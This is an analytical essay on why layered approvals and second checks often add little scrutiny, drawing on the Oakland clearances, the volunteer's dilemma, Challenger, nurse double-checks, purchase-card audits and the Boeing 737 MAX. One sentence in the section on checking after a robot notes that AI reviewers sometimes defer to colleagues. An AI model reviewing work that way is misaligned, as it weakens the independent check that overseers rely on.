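Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, compares hierarchies, where an approved idea faces a second hurdle, with polyarchies, where a rejected idea gets a second chance. He conjectures that hierarchies are especially bad for unfamiliar ideas, which even experts find hard to judge and to explain to each other. Such an idea may need only one supporter in a polyarchy, but in a tall hierarchy it needs everyone. Almost all the major office equipment companies failed to see much of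 a market for photocopying, with Xerox the exception. Two economics journals rejected the paper by Black and Scholes that transformed the pricing of financial derivatives, though one of them later accepted it. These examples include only rejected ideas that we now know were good.

He also thinks people eventually stop proposing what they expect others to reject. If the director refuses every unusual request, the data team will probably learn to ask for more of what it already has. The company's approval rate might even rise, because nobody would count the requests the team never made.

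### Seventy clearances in Oakland

The best-known use of this arithmetic concerns good projects that fail before they are completed. In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky studied a US government project in Oakland, California. The Economic Development Administration wanted to pay for an aircraft hangar and a terminal, and a company leasing the terminal would hire workers from minority groups. According to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the money was available, local people seemed to be in favour and there was little open conflict, but after several years almost nothing had happened.

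Pressman and Wildavsky thought the causes were "of a prosaic and everyday character". They counted seventy clearances that the project needed from its many participants. If each clearance has a 99% chance of success and all are independent, the chance of getting all seventy is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. At 95% each, it is 0.95⁷⁰, or less than 3%, so a federal programme that needed this many clearances would rarely succeed.

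But many policies do succeed, which suggests that something is wrong with the calculation. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, describes how Elinor Bowen relaxed the assumption that the clearances are independent. Her version gives a much higher chance of success and includes four tactics that people in government use: persisting, packaging clearances together, creating a bandwagon, and scaling the policy back to make it easier to accept.

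These tactics can greatly improve a project's chances. If its supporters can try each 95% clearance twice, and the second attempt is independent of the first, the chance of getting each one rises to 99.75%, and the chance of getting all seventy rises from less than 3% to about 84%. If they instead combine the seventy clearances into ten packages, each with a 95% chance, the project has a 60% chance of success. If there is a bandwagon, in which the first ten participants each have a 95% chance of agreeing and the other sixty then each have a 99.9% chance of following, the project has a 56% chance.

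Each of these tactics would also help a bad request. Suppose the data team can submit its request twice at every level, and the approvers' second decisions are independent of their first. An approver with a miss rate of 0.3 then passes 51% of bad requests, and three such approvers in sequence pass 13%, about five times as many as with a single submission per level. In a bandwagon, later participants agree partly because others already have, but a company wants its third approver to judge the request independently. Reducing the request may do no harm, or may even help. If the director's doubts persuade the team to ask for $250,000 instead of $400,000, the board gets the amount it would have chosen itself.

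Alexander re-examined the original model and found it weak. Its proof depends on its assumptions and computations, its probabilities have no empirical basis, and it fits only one special case of how governments carry out policies. He also suggests that success may require organisations to depend on one another. The Oakland project stalled, and its many clearances may well have been the reason, but the case does not establish that each clearance had a 95% chance of approval, or any other specific probability.

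The figures of 0.9 and 0.3 for approvers are no better founded. They show how the probabilities combine, but 2.7% is not an estimate of the share of bad requests three real managers would pass.

### What does a fourth approver add?

If the insurance company added a fourth approver to the data team's request, with the same miss rate as before, the share of bad requests that pass would fall from 2.7% to 0.8% under Sah and Stiglitz's assumptions. Those assumptions leave out two things that are likely to matter.

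In the model, each approver evaluates the project itself and sends only the approval to the next level. In a real chain, the director may see only the department head's summary, and the chief executive a summary of that. If the department head doesn't mention that machines are sitting idle, nobody above him can object on that ground, however carefully they read. The approvers' mistakes then tend to fall on the same requests, and if they always did, a hundred approvers would stop no more bad requests than one would. But approvers with different information can also do better than they would if their mistakes were independent. If a purchasing officer catches every bad request that the director misses, the two together miss none, even if each alone misses 30%.

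Second, Sah and Stiglitz treat each approver's miss rate as fixed. They showed that each approver does best by following his own evidence, whatever the others do, if all of them share the organisation's aims, pass at least half of the good requests, and pass no more than half of the bad ones. But this part of the model assumes that approvers get their evidence without any time or effort. A real approver has to spend time reading, and may spend less of it when three other people are also going to sign.

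The fourth approver reduces the number of bad requests that get through as long as everyone's miss rate stays below about 0.41. If all four become less careful and their miss rates rise from 0.3 to 0.5, they pass 6.3% of bad requests, more than twice as many as the three careful approvers did. To find out whether the extra approver had weakened control, the company would need to know how often each approver passes bad requests, with and without the others, and whether they tend to pass the same ones.

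## Why might an approver rely on the other signatures?

An approver may be tempted to read a request less carefully when other people will also sign it. This resembles a problem that Diekmann (1985) modelled in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, where a whole group benefits if one member makes a sacrifice, but everyone would rather leave it to somebody else. Diekmann linked this problem to the "diffusion of responsibility" that the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané found in emergencies, where bystanders are less likely to help if other people are present.

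### Leaving it to someone else

Suppose that reading the data team's request properly takes an approver $50 worth of effort and always reveals whether the request is bad. If a bad request gets through, everyone who signed it loses part of their bonus. Allowing for the chance that the request is fine, each approver expects to lose $200 if nobody reads it. A lone approver therefore always reads the request, because the expected loss is greater than the effort.

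With two approvers, each wants to read only if the other doesn't. The department head could always read and the director never, or the other way round, but they would have to agree on which. If they can't, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is one where each reads some requests at random. Let *q* be the probability that an approver signs without reading. With *n* approvers, one who doesn't read loses $200 only if none of the others reads either, which has probability *q*ⁿ⁻¹. One who does read pays $50 whatever happens. In equilibrium the two options must cost the same, since otherwise everyone would pick the cheaper one every time:

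200 × *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = 50, so *q* = (1/4)^(1/(*n* − 1))

The chance that nobody reads the request is *q*ⁿ, or (1/4)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)). For other costs, 1/4 becomes the cost of reading divided by what each approver loses if nobody reads.

| Approvers | Chance that each signs unread | Chance that nobody reads | Average number of readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 1.5 |
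| 5 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 1.5 |

Going from two approvers to five adds three signatures but almost no reading. The approvers don't save anything either, because each still expects to lose $50, the same as if he read every request.

The table makes extra approvers look worse than they are, because it is based on one reader catching every bad request. If readers miss 30% of bad requests, as in the earlier examples, reading prevents only 70% of the loss, and the ratio in the formula rises from 0.25 to about 0.36. One approver then passes 30% of bad requests, two pass 13%, three pass 21% and five pass 28%. Adding a second approver helps a lot, but adding a third does harm, and seven approvers pass about as many bad requests as one.

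People volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave students in Mannheim a version for money in which volunteering cost half of what it gained, and analysed the answers of the 301 who had understood it. In pairs, 39% left the job to the other person, compared with 50% in the equilibrium. In groups of five, 72% left it to the others, compared with 84%. If he had matched the students at random, the larger groups would have done only slightly worse, with nobody volunteering in about 19% of them and 15% of the pairs, compared with 42% and 25% in the equilibrium.

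Larger groups need not do worse. Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, assumes that people dislike unknown odds to some degree. In her model, adding members to a small group may make it less likely that anyone volunteers, but in larger groups some members always volunteer.

### Does it help to know who comes last?

Approvers in a chain know who signs first and last. If each could also see whether anyone before her had read the request, the problem would disappear. The last approver would read any request that nobody else had read, since $50 is less than $200. The earlier approvers would count on that and sign without reading, so the last approver would read every request, and the company would have one real check no matter how many people signed.

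A signature doesn't show whether the signer read the request, so the last approver has to guess, and her decision is almost the same as if all the approvers chose at once. Her position in the chain can still help if it makes one person the obvious choice to read the request. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people who can't communicate often coordinate on whichever solution stands out.

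Diekmann tested this by giving one player in each pair a much lower cost for doing the job. Only 5% of the players with the low cost left it to their partner, while 81% of those with the high cost did. At those rates, nobody would have volunteered in about 4% of such pairs. But in groups of five, where one player's cost was only slightly lower, 70% of the players with the lower cost left the job to the others.

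In the insurance company, the department head knows the most about computing, and the chief executive's signature commits the money. If the department head thinks the final signature is the one that counts, and the chief executive thinks the department head has been through the details, nobody reads the request.

### Formal and real authority

An approver may also sign without much scrutiny when hers is the only signature. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The director has formal authority over the data team's request. If she knows far less about computing than the team does, and the team wants roughly what she wants, endorsing the request may be the best she can do, which leaves the team with real authority.

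In their model, the superior learns what the possible projects are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate learns it with probability *e*. A superior who knows picks her favourite project, worth *B* to her. One who doesn't know accepts the subordinate's proposal if he has one, and gets *αB* on average, where *α* measures how closely their interests agree. Before the cost of finding out, she can expect:

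*E* × *B* + (1 − *E*) × *e* × *α* × *B*

Suppose *B* is $100,000 and *α* is 0.6. Suppose also that the subordinate knows what he is proposing 90% of the time, and the director finds out for herself 20% of the time. She can expect $63,200, of which $43,200 comes from proposals she approves without understanding them. If she refused everything she didn't understand, she could expect $20,000.

The model assumes that the superior gains something from any proposal an informed subordinate makes. But some spending requests would do more harm than good, so an approver who knows nothing about a request should sign only if the average request is worth approving, as in the earlier example where 90 of the 100 requests were good.

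Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. An overloaded superior has little time to learn about each decision and "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". Urgency has a similar effect. External members of a thesis jury who get involved only once they receive the thesis usually have to accept it, and the data team could put the director in the same position by sending its request two days before the current contract runs out. When there are several superiors, each also has less reason to step in because they share the benefit, as in the volunteer's dilemma.

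The model also supports Nou's point that a subordinate investigates more when his decision will stand. His choice goes through only when the superior is uninformed, so his reward for investigating is proportional to 1 − *E*. If the director goes from understanding 20% of proposals to 60%, that reward halves, and the subordinate may investigate less.

A subordinate may also tell his superior less when she has formal authority. Aghion and Tirole show that this can happen when their aims differ enough, because she could use what he tells her to overrule him.

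### What a summary leaves out

Higher approvers may know less even when nobody withholds anything, because each level shortens the case before passing it up. The best-known account of this is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A seal in one of the booster rockets had failed in cold weather.

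Engineers had found damage to these seals after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable, and reported this to a series of reviews before the next launch. The higher reviews covered much more of the shuttle, so the presentations were shorter and senior officials saw less of the data and doubt behind the conclusion. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy". The way NASA divided its work and reporting kept people at the top from knowing what the engineers knew, and she thought this could happen without anyone hiding anything. On the evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold. Their own managers overruled them, and the NASA managers who had heard the argument did not pass it on to the officials who made the final decision.

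A spending request loses detail in much the same way. Suppose the data team's twenty pages contain twelve facts that matter, the department head includes six of them in his summary for the director, and she includes three in hers for the chief executive. If they chose at random, the fact about the idle machines would have a one in four chance of reaching the chief executive. The real chance is probably lower, because someone recommending a request they have approved has little reason to include the facts against it. Qualifications tend to disappear too, so "demand may double if the new pricing project goes ahead" can easily become "demand will double".

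### Two people watching one process

Psychologists call it "social loafing" when people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey tested for it in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, with 36 people in a simulated chemical plant. Along with two other tasks, participants monitored an automated system that diagnosed the state of reaction chambers, and they could check each diagnosis against the raw data. In one condition, they worked alone. In the other, they believed that a partner at the next workstation was monitoring the same system and that only the team's result would count.

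People working alone fully checked 112 of the 144 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person alone. They made 169 checks, 44 of which duplicated the other partner's. If each had checked as many diagnoses as people working alone, and independently of the other, they would have covered about 137.

With only 36 participants, the experiment can't rule out that adding a second person helped modestly. But the trend over the 48 minutes was for people working alone to check slightly more and people with partners to check slightly less. Cymek and colleagues also cite the political scientist Scott Sagan's calculation that if each person added to a crew makes everyone about 15% less reliable, two or three people still do better than one, but larger crews eventually do worse.

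The loafing mostly disappears when people expect feedback on their own performance. In two further experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018), people with a partner found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair found no more than one person did. When participants expected individual feedback, they performed about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, an earlier study from the same university, also found that expected feedback reduced the effect.

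This kind of feedback is hard to give an approver. The experimenters knew which failures the participants should have found, but the insurance company may never learn that the data team didn't need the extra machines.

### Checking after a robot

Approvers in a chain work one after another, and each can see that the previous one approved. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a similar arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards. One group worked alone. The other group received pictures on which a robot had supposedly already marked the defects. The marks were perfect for the first 240 pictures, but five of the 24 defects in the last 80 were left unmarked.

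The students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, missing about 15%, while the students checking after the robot found 3.3, missing about 34%. Yet both groups spent about the same time on each picture, uncovered about the same area of it with the mouse, and said they had tried hard. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the second group looked without really seeing. If that is right, the time an approver spends on a request doesn't show how well she checked it.

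Even so, the robot and the person together missed far fewer defects than a person alone. The robot missed 5 of the 96 defects, and the person then missed an average of 1.7 of those five, so fewer than 2% got past both. Students working alone missed about 20%. The person checking after the robot was less careful than they should have been, but having a person check afterwards didn't make the robot less thorough. When all the approvers are human, the first can relax too, knowing that others will check later. AI reviewers also sometimes defer to colleagues.

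People also check less when they follow a reliable human colleague. Cymek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers learned that the first was nearly always right, they checked less and less often, and missed more of the remaining defects than people working alone.

### Double-checking medicine

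Researchers have been able to study second checks outside the laboratory because many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. Westbrook (2026) argues in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop making these checks mandatory. Her team watched 298 nurses give about 5,100 doses to children in one hospital. The hospital's policy required the two nurses to check independently for nearly 70% of the doses, but only 1% of these checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information as they checked, which makes it easy for the second nurse to see what the first has told her to expect.

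The team found no association between these double-checks and fewer or less serious errors. The comparison is weaker than it looks from the total, because only about 230 of the doses that needed a double-check went without a complete one. For the other medicines, nurses could decide whether to ask for a second check. There were 29 errors per 100 doses when they asked for one and 37 when they didn't. Nurses may be good at noticing when they need help, though the doses they chose to double-check may also have differed in other ways.

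Westbrook also cites an American children's intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 children.

People sometimes skip most of a check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants typically carried out one of the seven steps in the double-check. People can also review a mistake without noticing it. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double-check, all of which reached the patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together and didn't recognise it as wrong.

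### When a second checker helps

Other studies of medicines did find a benefit from double-checking. A classic comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. That is 29% fewer errors, but it takes more than 1,100 double-checks to prevent one error, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, a simulation by Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), found that a third of the pairs who double-checked identified errors, compared with 9% of those who single-checked, so most double-checking pairs still missed them.

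The wording of the instructions can matter more than the number of people checking. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* lists a simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that included a specific instruction to verify the patient's identity. A director who has to confirm that the team's existing machines are busy will probably check more than one who only has to confirm that she has reviewed the request.

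Independence seems to help too. McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025), in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*, had 198 people work in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together, but this doesn't show whether either method is better than one person checking alone. An earlier review by McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, found nine studies outside healthcare, mostly of fair quality. Two people did not detect errors better than one in any of them.

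Westbrook and her colleagues then tested whether double-checking would work in hospitals if the second nurse checked independently. In their simulation, 82 nurses prepared medicines with planted errors, sometimes alone and sometimes with an independent second checker. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 83% of the errors with a second nurse and 63% alone. Less experienced nurses caught 67% with a second nurse and 73% alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Independent checking therefore helped only the more experienced nurses, and most of the nurses said it wasn't feasible on a busy ward.

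Checkers don't always have to work separately. 2 Minute Medicine's *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events* reports a trial in which pairs of emergency doctors regularly discussed their patients, with one presenting a case and the other giving feedback. Adverse events fell significantly, mainly because there were fewer near misses. Hearing the first doctor's view before forming his own should have biased the second doctor, but he also had to give an opinion on the case. A nurse confirming a dose, or a director adding the second of three signatures, can say yes without giving an opinion.

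Most of these tasks also had a right answer that the checker could look up, such as the dose on the patient's chart. In the rail experiment, people were more accurate when they only had to match information than when they had to analyse it critically. Deciding whether a data team needs $400,000 of computing is much closer to critical analysis, and the approver has no right answer to look up.

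## What do records of real approvals show?

No published study seems to have followed the same requests up one approval chain and measured how closely each level checked them. The best evidence covers single approval steps, and much of it comes from US government purchase cards, which are charge cards that let employees buy small items without a contract. Every month an approving official, often the employee's supervisor, must review the purchases and certify the bill. Auditors can look for signs that the review took place.

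The results of such audits are easy to misread. A purchase may have been sensible even if nobody checked its approval. An approver who finds no problems may have missed some, or there may have been none to find. A check that stops bad purchases can still cost more than it saves.

### Approvals that nobody checked

*Purchase Cards* (2002) describes an audit of five Army sites by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress. The auditors did not count the approver's signature on the bill as evidence of a review, because the Army needed it to pay the bank whether or not anyone had reviewed the purchases. They accepted almost any other trace of a review, such as a tick or a note. The last column of this table gives GAO's estimates, which have margins of error of roughly 8 to 14 points. The two columns before it give averages calculated from GAO's figures.

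| Army site | Cardholders per approver | Purchases per approver in 2001 | Purchases with no trace of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower Army Medical Center | 3.3 | 425 | 86% |
| Fort Benning | 2.8 | 274 | 73% |
| Fort Hood | 3.9 | 345 | 66% |
| Texas Army National Guard | 16.8 | 781 | 41% |
| Natick | 2.4 | 189 | 40% |

GAO thought heavy workloads were partly to blame. One approver at Eisenhower had 18 cardholders, one of whom spent about $100,000 a month, and he said he had no time to review their purchases. Workload can't be the whole explanation, because approvers in Texas had by far the most purchases each and one of the lowest failure rates. They had often passed the reviews on to subordinates. When one of these subordinates was ill for a long time, nobody reviewed the purchases, and the approver didn't notice.

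A missing tick doesn't prove that nobody did a review, as some approvers told GAO they had done reviews without documenting them. Other cases leave less doubt. One certified bill carried a note that the approver had not reviewed the transactions. At Fort Hood, an approver certified a $2,748 bill for storage containers that wrongly included $808 for shipping. The Army got the money back after the auditors spotted the mistake, about seven months after the purchase.

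The same audit comes closest to recording several levels of one chain. Each site had a coordinator who was supposed to inspect the approvers' records every year, but none of the five did so systematically. The coordinator for Eisenhower oversaw 162 approvers and inspected eight. Above the coordinators, the Army's major commands reviewed each site every two years, usually for a week, and looked mostly at its contracts. At headquarters, the coordinator for the whole programme had no staff and did no such checks.

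Scrutiny therefore seems to have become weaker towards the top. But GAO measured failure rates only for the first approvers, and people at higher levels supervised those approvers rather than deciding on the same purchases again. The audit can't show whether an approver reads less carefully when someone else will also sign.

Army managers set targets for using the cards and for paying bills quickly, but none for reviewing purchases. This choice of targets may explain more of the agency loss than the number of approval levels does.

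Recent audits describe similar problems on a larger scale. The US Department of Veterans Affairs allows an approver for prosthetics purchases to oversee up to 40 card accounts. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Nineteen Officials Are Supposed to Watch $864 Million in Prosthetics Purchases* (2026), 19 approvers exceeded that limit and together were responsible for about 923,000 purchases in a year. That is about 190 purchases per approver per working day, or about two and a half minutes for each if they did nothing else for eight hours. The department's inspector general analysed summary data and did not show that any of these purchases was improper.

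The inspector general did examine individual purchases of medicines made outside the department's main supply contract. VA OIG's *Audit of Pharmaceutical Purchases Made Outside the Prime Vendor Contract* (2026) is based on visits to seven medical facilities and a sample of 350 transactions. Approvers "generally performed cursory reviews" and did not verify that purchases were necessary or good value. For about 93% of open-market purchases, staff had no evidence that they had researched prices.

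Sometimes the approval comes too late to stop the purchase. The Prince George's County Council's *Performance Audit Office of Procurement Purchasing Card Program* (2025), from Maryland, found that 37% of the transactions tested had approval dates after the purchase. It also found that a former agency head had approved their own purchases.

These failure rates don't measure how much money was lost. In September 2026, the inspector general of the US Department of Transportation reported that 45 of 107 sampled card purchases had failed at least one required control, and projected that $123 million worth of purchases across the department had done so. Bureaucracy Times' *DOT Has a $123 Million Purchase-Card Problem. DOT Disputes the Math* (2026) reports that the department preferred a figure of about $281,000, the total for ten sampled purchases that broke the rules on competition. The first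 figure includes useful purchases with incomplete paperwork, and the second covers only the sample. Neither figure measures how much less the department would have spent if every approver had done the job properly.

### Checks that found nothing

GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) examined a random sample of 300 small purchases from more than 17 million across the government. It estimated that 11% lacked an approver's sign-off after the purchase, and some approvers had signed only after the auditors asked for proof. But it found little evidence of fraud, and a separate search through types of purchase that looked risky found no improper ones.

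The gap between the 11% and the Army's 40 to 86% is not evidence that approvers had become more careful, because the two audits used different tests. The 2002 audit required evidence of a review beyond the signature, whereas the later one accepted the approval itself. An approver who signed every bill without reading it would have failed the first test and passed the second.

The lack of fraud is reassuring, but a sample of 300 can easily miss something rare. Even if all 300 purchases were honest, up to about 1% of the 17 million, or 170,000 purchases, could still have been fraudulent. Most cardholders may simply be honest, or they may behave because they think someone might check.

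The same uncertainty makes it hard to judge an individual approver. Suppose a department head receives 200 requests a year and only one of them is bad. He reads them all carefully but has a 30% chance of missing the bad one. If he misses it, his record will be identical to that of someone who signed all 200 without reading them. His director could learn more by rechecking some of the requests he approved, or by planting a few bad ones.

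Some poorly hidden frauds lasted for years. GAO's *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008) describes a postmaster whose monthly statements for 15 months contained only charges for two internet dating services. The Postal Service authorised and paid all of them. At the Department of Agriculture, a cardholder embezzled more than $642,000 over six years. The department's routine checks (police patrols, in the earlier terminology) missed the fraud, and it found out only when a whistleblower (a fire alarm) reported her.

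That audit also estimated that 41% of purchases lacked proper authorisation or proof that someone other than the cardholder had received the goods. For purchases above $2,500, the figure was 48%. The auditors also tested the larger purchases for competition, so the two figures aren't fully comparable, but they don't show that approvers were more careful with larger purchases.

### Checks that cost more than they saved

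Purchase cards exist because the older system had too many steps. According to the agency that runs the programme, replacing paper-based purchasing with cards saved the government about $1.8 billion a year. In 1997, a study of the Defense Department's cards found that requiring formal approval through the chain of command before every purchase was hindering their wider use. GAO didn't want to bring that requirement back, and accepted blanket approval for routine purchases as a reasonable control. Nobody knows how much the government loses through fraud and waste on the cards, so the net benefit is uncertain, but the losses would have to be very large to cancel out the savings.

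The strongest evidence that prior approval can do harm comes from an experiment with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, reported in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021). It involved 600 procurement officers in 26 districts, who bought everyday supplies for public offices. Normally, a monitor in a separate accounting office had to approve a purchase before the government would pay, and could keep asking for more documents. The experiment gave some officers more cash to spend without prior approval and limited which documents the monitor could demand. It offered others a bonus for good performance. Some officers got both, and a control group got neither.

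Autonomy alone reduced prices by 9% without reducing quality, not counting any of the monitor's time. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect, except where the monitor did not delay approvals.

This makes sense if different districts had different problems. An officer whose paperwork sits with the monitor for months can't get a good price however hard he tries, because suppliers probably charge more when they expect to wait for their money. Giving him authority helps, but a bonus doesn't. If the monitor is quick, the officer's own effort matters more, so a bonus can work. Records of how officers spent their time support this explanation. Bandiera and colleagues found that autonomy led officers to spend more time on purchasing, but the extra time reduced prices only where monitors caused delays.

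VoxDev's *Autonomy* concludes that monitoring before payment is probably doing more harm than good in many places, and recommends more autonomy combined with rigorous audits afterwards. That is reasonable for printer paper, where an auditor can easily compare prices later. The main danger with the data team's $400,000 request is that the company doesn't need the computing at all, and an audit after the contract has started may come too late.

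Some evidence suggests that scrutiny can do harm in richer countries too. Carril (2019), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement*, studied US federal contracts around a threshold above which buyers must follow more rules and face more oversight. Contracts subject to more scrutiny performed worse. But when Hungary let public bodies avoid open auctions below a certain value, the added discretion raised prices and the work went to less productive contractors. The effect of a rule seems to depend heavily on what officials do without it.

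### Why do purchases cluster just below a limit?

If nobody adjusted purchases to fit the rules, the number of contracts should fall smoothly as their value rises. Suppose a city would normally sign 48 contracts worth between $95,000 and $100,000 and 46 worth between $100,000 and $105,000. If its records show 80 in the lower range and 15 in the higher, officials have probably moved about thirty contracts below a $100,000 limit. Economists call this bunching and have found it in several countries.

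Most of these studies concern legal thresholds, not approval limits inside an organisation. A buyer who crosses a legal threshold has to use a more formal procedure, such as an open auction, but doesn't necessarily need a more senior signature. The temptation to stay below the limit is similar, though. A requester who does so deliberately presumably expects the next step to bring a refusal, awkward questions or a month's delay.

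One explanation for bunching is favouritism. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which firms could compete for contracts below new thresholds. Contracts soon clustered below those thresholds, especially for construction and services. The manipulated contracts were about three times as likely to go to firms whose owners could remain anonymous. Officials who only wanted to avoid paperwork would have no obvious reason to prefer such firms.

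But officials may also be avoiding rules that make purchasing worse. Italy regulates public purchasing very strictly, and researchers who studied it suggest in a VoxEU column that getting around the rules might improve the quality of purchasing as well as allow abuse. *Procurement with Manipulation*, by Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, found substantial manipulation in Italian public works by administrations under appointed officials, but not by those under elected ones. Elected officials may fear voters more, though the two kinds of administration probably differ in other ways.

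A third possibility is that people buy less. Carril found that the extra scrutiny changed the size of some US contracts and discouraged other purchases. The limit can save money without a dean reading anything, as when a department head trims a $10,400 request to $9,900 by leaving out something unnecessary. But it does harm if he gives up on a useful $15,000 instrument because the form is too long.

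A few buyers can also produce the overall pattern. FREE Policy Briefs' *Buyer Heterogeneity in Public Procurement* (2015) reports that most of the bunching in a set of Italian construction contracts came from one large state-owned company, while local administrations did much less of it. An organisation that finds a cluster below one of its limits should therefore check who made the purchases before changing the limit for everyone.

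Sometimes the records of a single purchase are enough to show that someone split a payment to avoid a limit. In the transport audit, a cardholder at the Federal Aviation Administration arranged for a supplier to spread a $24,591 bill over several months to stay under a spending limit. A cardholder at the Department of Agriculture paid for a Toyota Land Cruiser with three cheques because the price was above the limit for a single cheque.

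### Investment decisions in companies

Companies rarely let outsiders examine their approval records, so most evidence about approvals comes from interviews and surveys. In 1986, Marc Ross published a study of how twelve large manufacturers chose investment projects. Several of them gave plants and divisions a fixed amount for small projects and, in effect, required those projects to earn far more than the company's cost of capital. Large projects went to senior managers, who examined them individually and accepted lower returns.

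A company that works this way might refuse a $50,000 project expected to return 25% a year and accept a $50 million one expected to return 18%. Requiring a higher return from small projects may be a quick substitute for scrutiny, even though it looks irrational. Senior managers have no time to read hundreds of small proposals, and the higher requirement allows for some exaggeration by the people who write them. But it also stops good small projects from people who didn't exaggerate.

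John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri surveyed more than 1,000 chief executives and chief financial officers for a study published in 2015. Chief executives were least willing to share decisions about mergers and acquisitions. They delegated more in large or complex companies, and less when they knew a lot about the project. This roughly matches Aghion and Tirole's theory, in which a superior who knows little has less to gain from keeping the decision.

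*The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*, another survey of chief financial officers, found that top managers knew divisions might take advantage of them and used layers of approval, budgets and reporting requirements to prevent it. Even so, substantial parts of the capital budget did not need their approval. For the decisions they did make, they relied heavily on their opinion of the divisional manager's ability. This isn't necessarily careless, since a good manager's requests are probably better on average, but it may make a bad request from a manager they trust easier to approve than a good request from one they don't know.

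These surveys show who decides and what they say they consider, but not how long they spent on each proposal or how many bad ones they approved.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For decades it has let some of the manufacturer's own engineers approve parts of the design on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA once appointed these engineers, and they reported directly to it. In 2009, the FAA authorised Boeing to select and manage them through its own unit. The unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff oversaw it. Boeing both requested the approvals and employed many of the people who granted them.

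Boeing designed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus. Its larger engines affected how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to switch to the MAX without simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if that training proved necessary.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Earlier that year, Boeing had changed MCAS so that it could operate at low speeds and move the tail surface that controls the aircraft's pitch by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the change. The FAA's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers and the staff who set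 pilot training requirements told the inspector general they did not. At the request of Boeing's chief technical pilot for the aircraft, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, false readings from a sensor made it repeatedly push down the nose of a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the sea off Indonesia. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed after the same failure. The two crashes killed 346 people.

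This failure differed from the Army's because people at Boeing did examine MCAS, and some saw evidence of danger. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic". In its safety analysis, Boeing assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds. At least four of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, and none of them told the FAA.

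The committee concluded that the FAA had delegated too much and that the arrangement created conflicts of interest. It also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded reported undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey is a good reason to doubt that these employees could act as independent approvers, though it doesn't prove that pressure caused the silence about MCAS.

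Delegation still had serious defenders after the crashes. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the certification system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating. US airlines had become extremely safe while the system was in use, and manufacturers' engineers often know more about a new design than the regulator can. The committee also doubted that certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have made it safer. Daniel Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

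The FAA did not always do better when it made decisions itself. Its managers overruled FAA specialists who wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, and accepted Boeing's position. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

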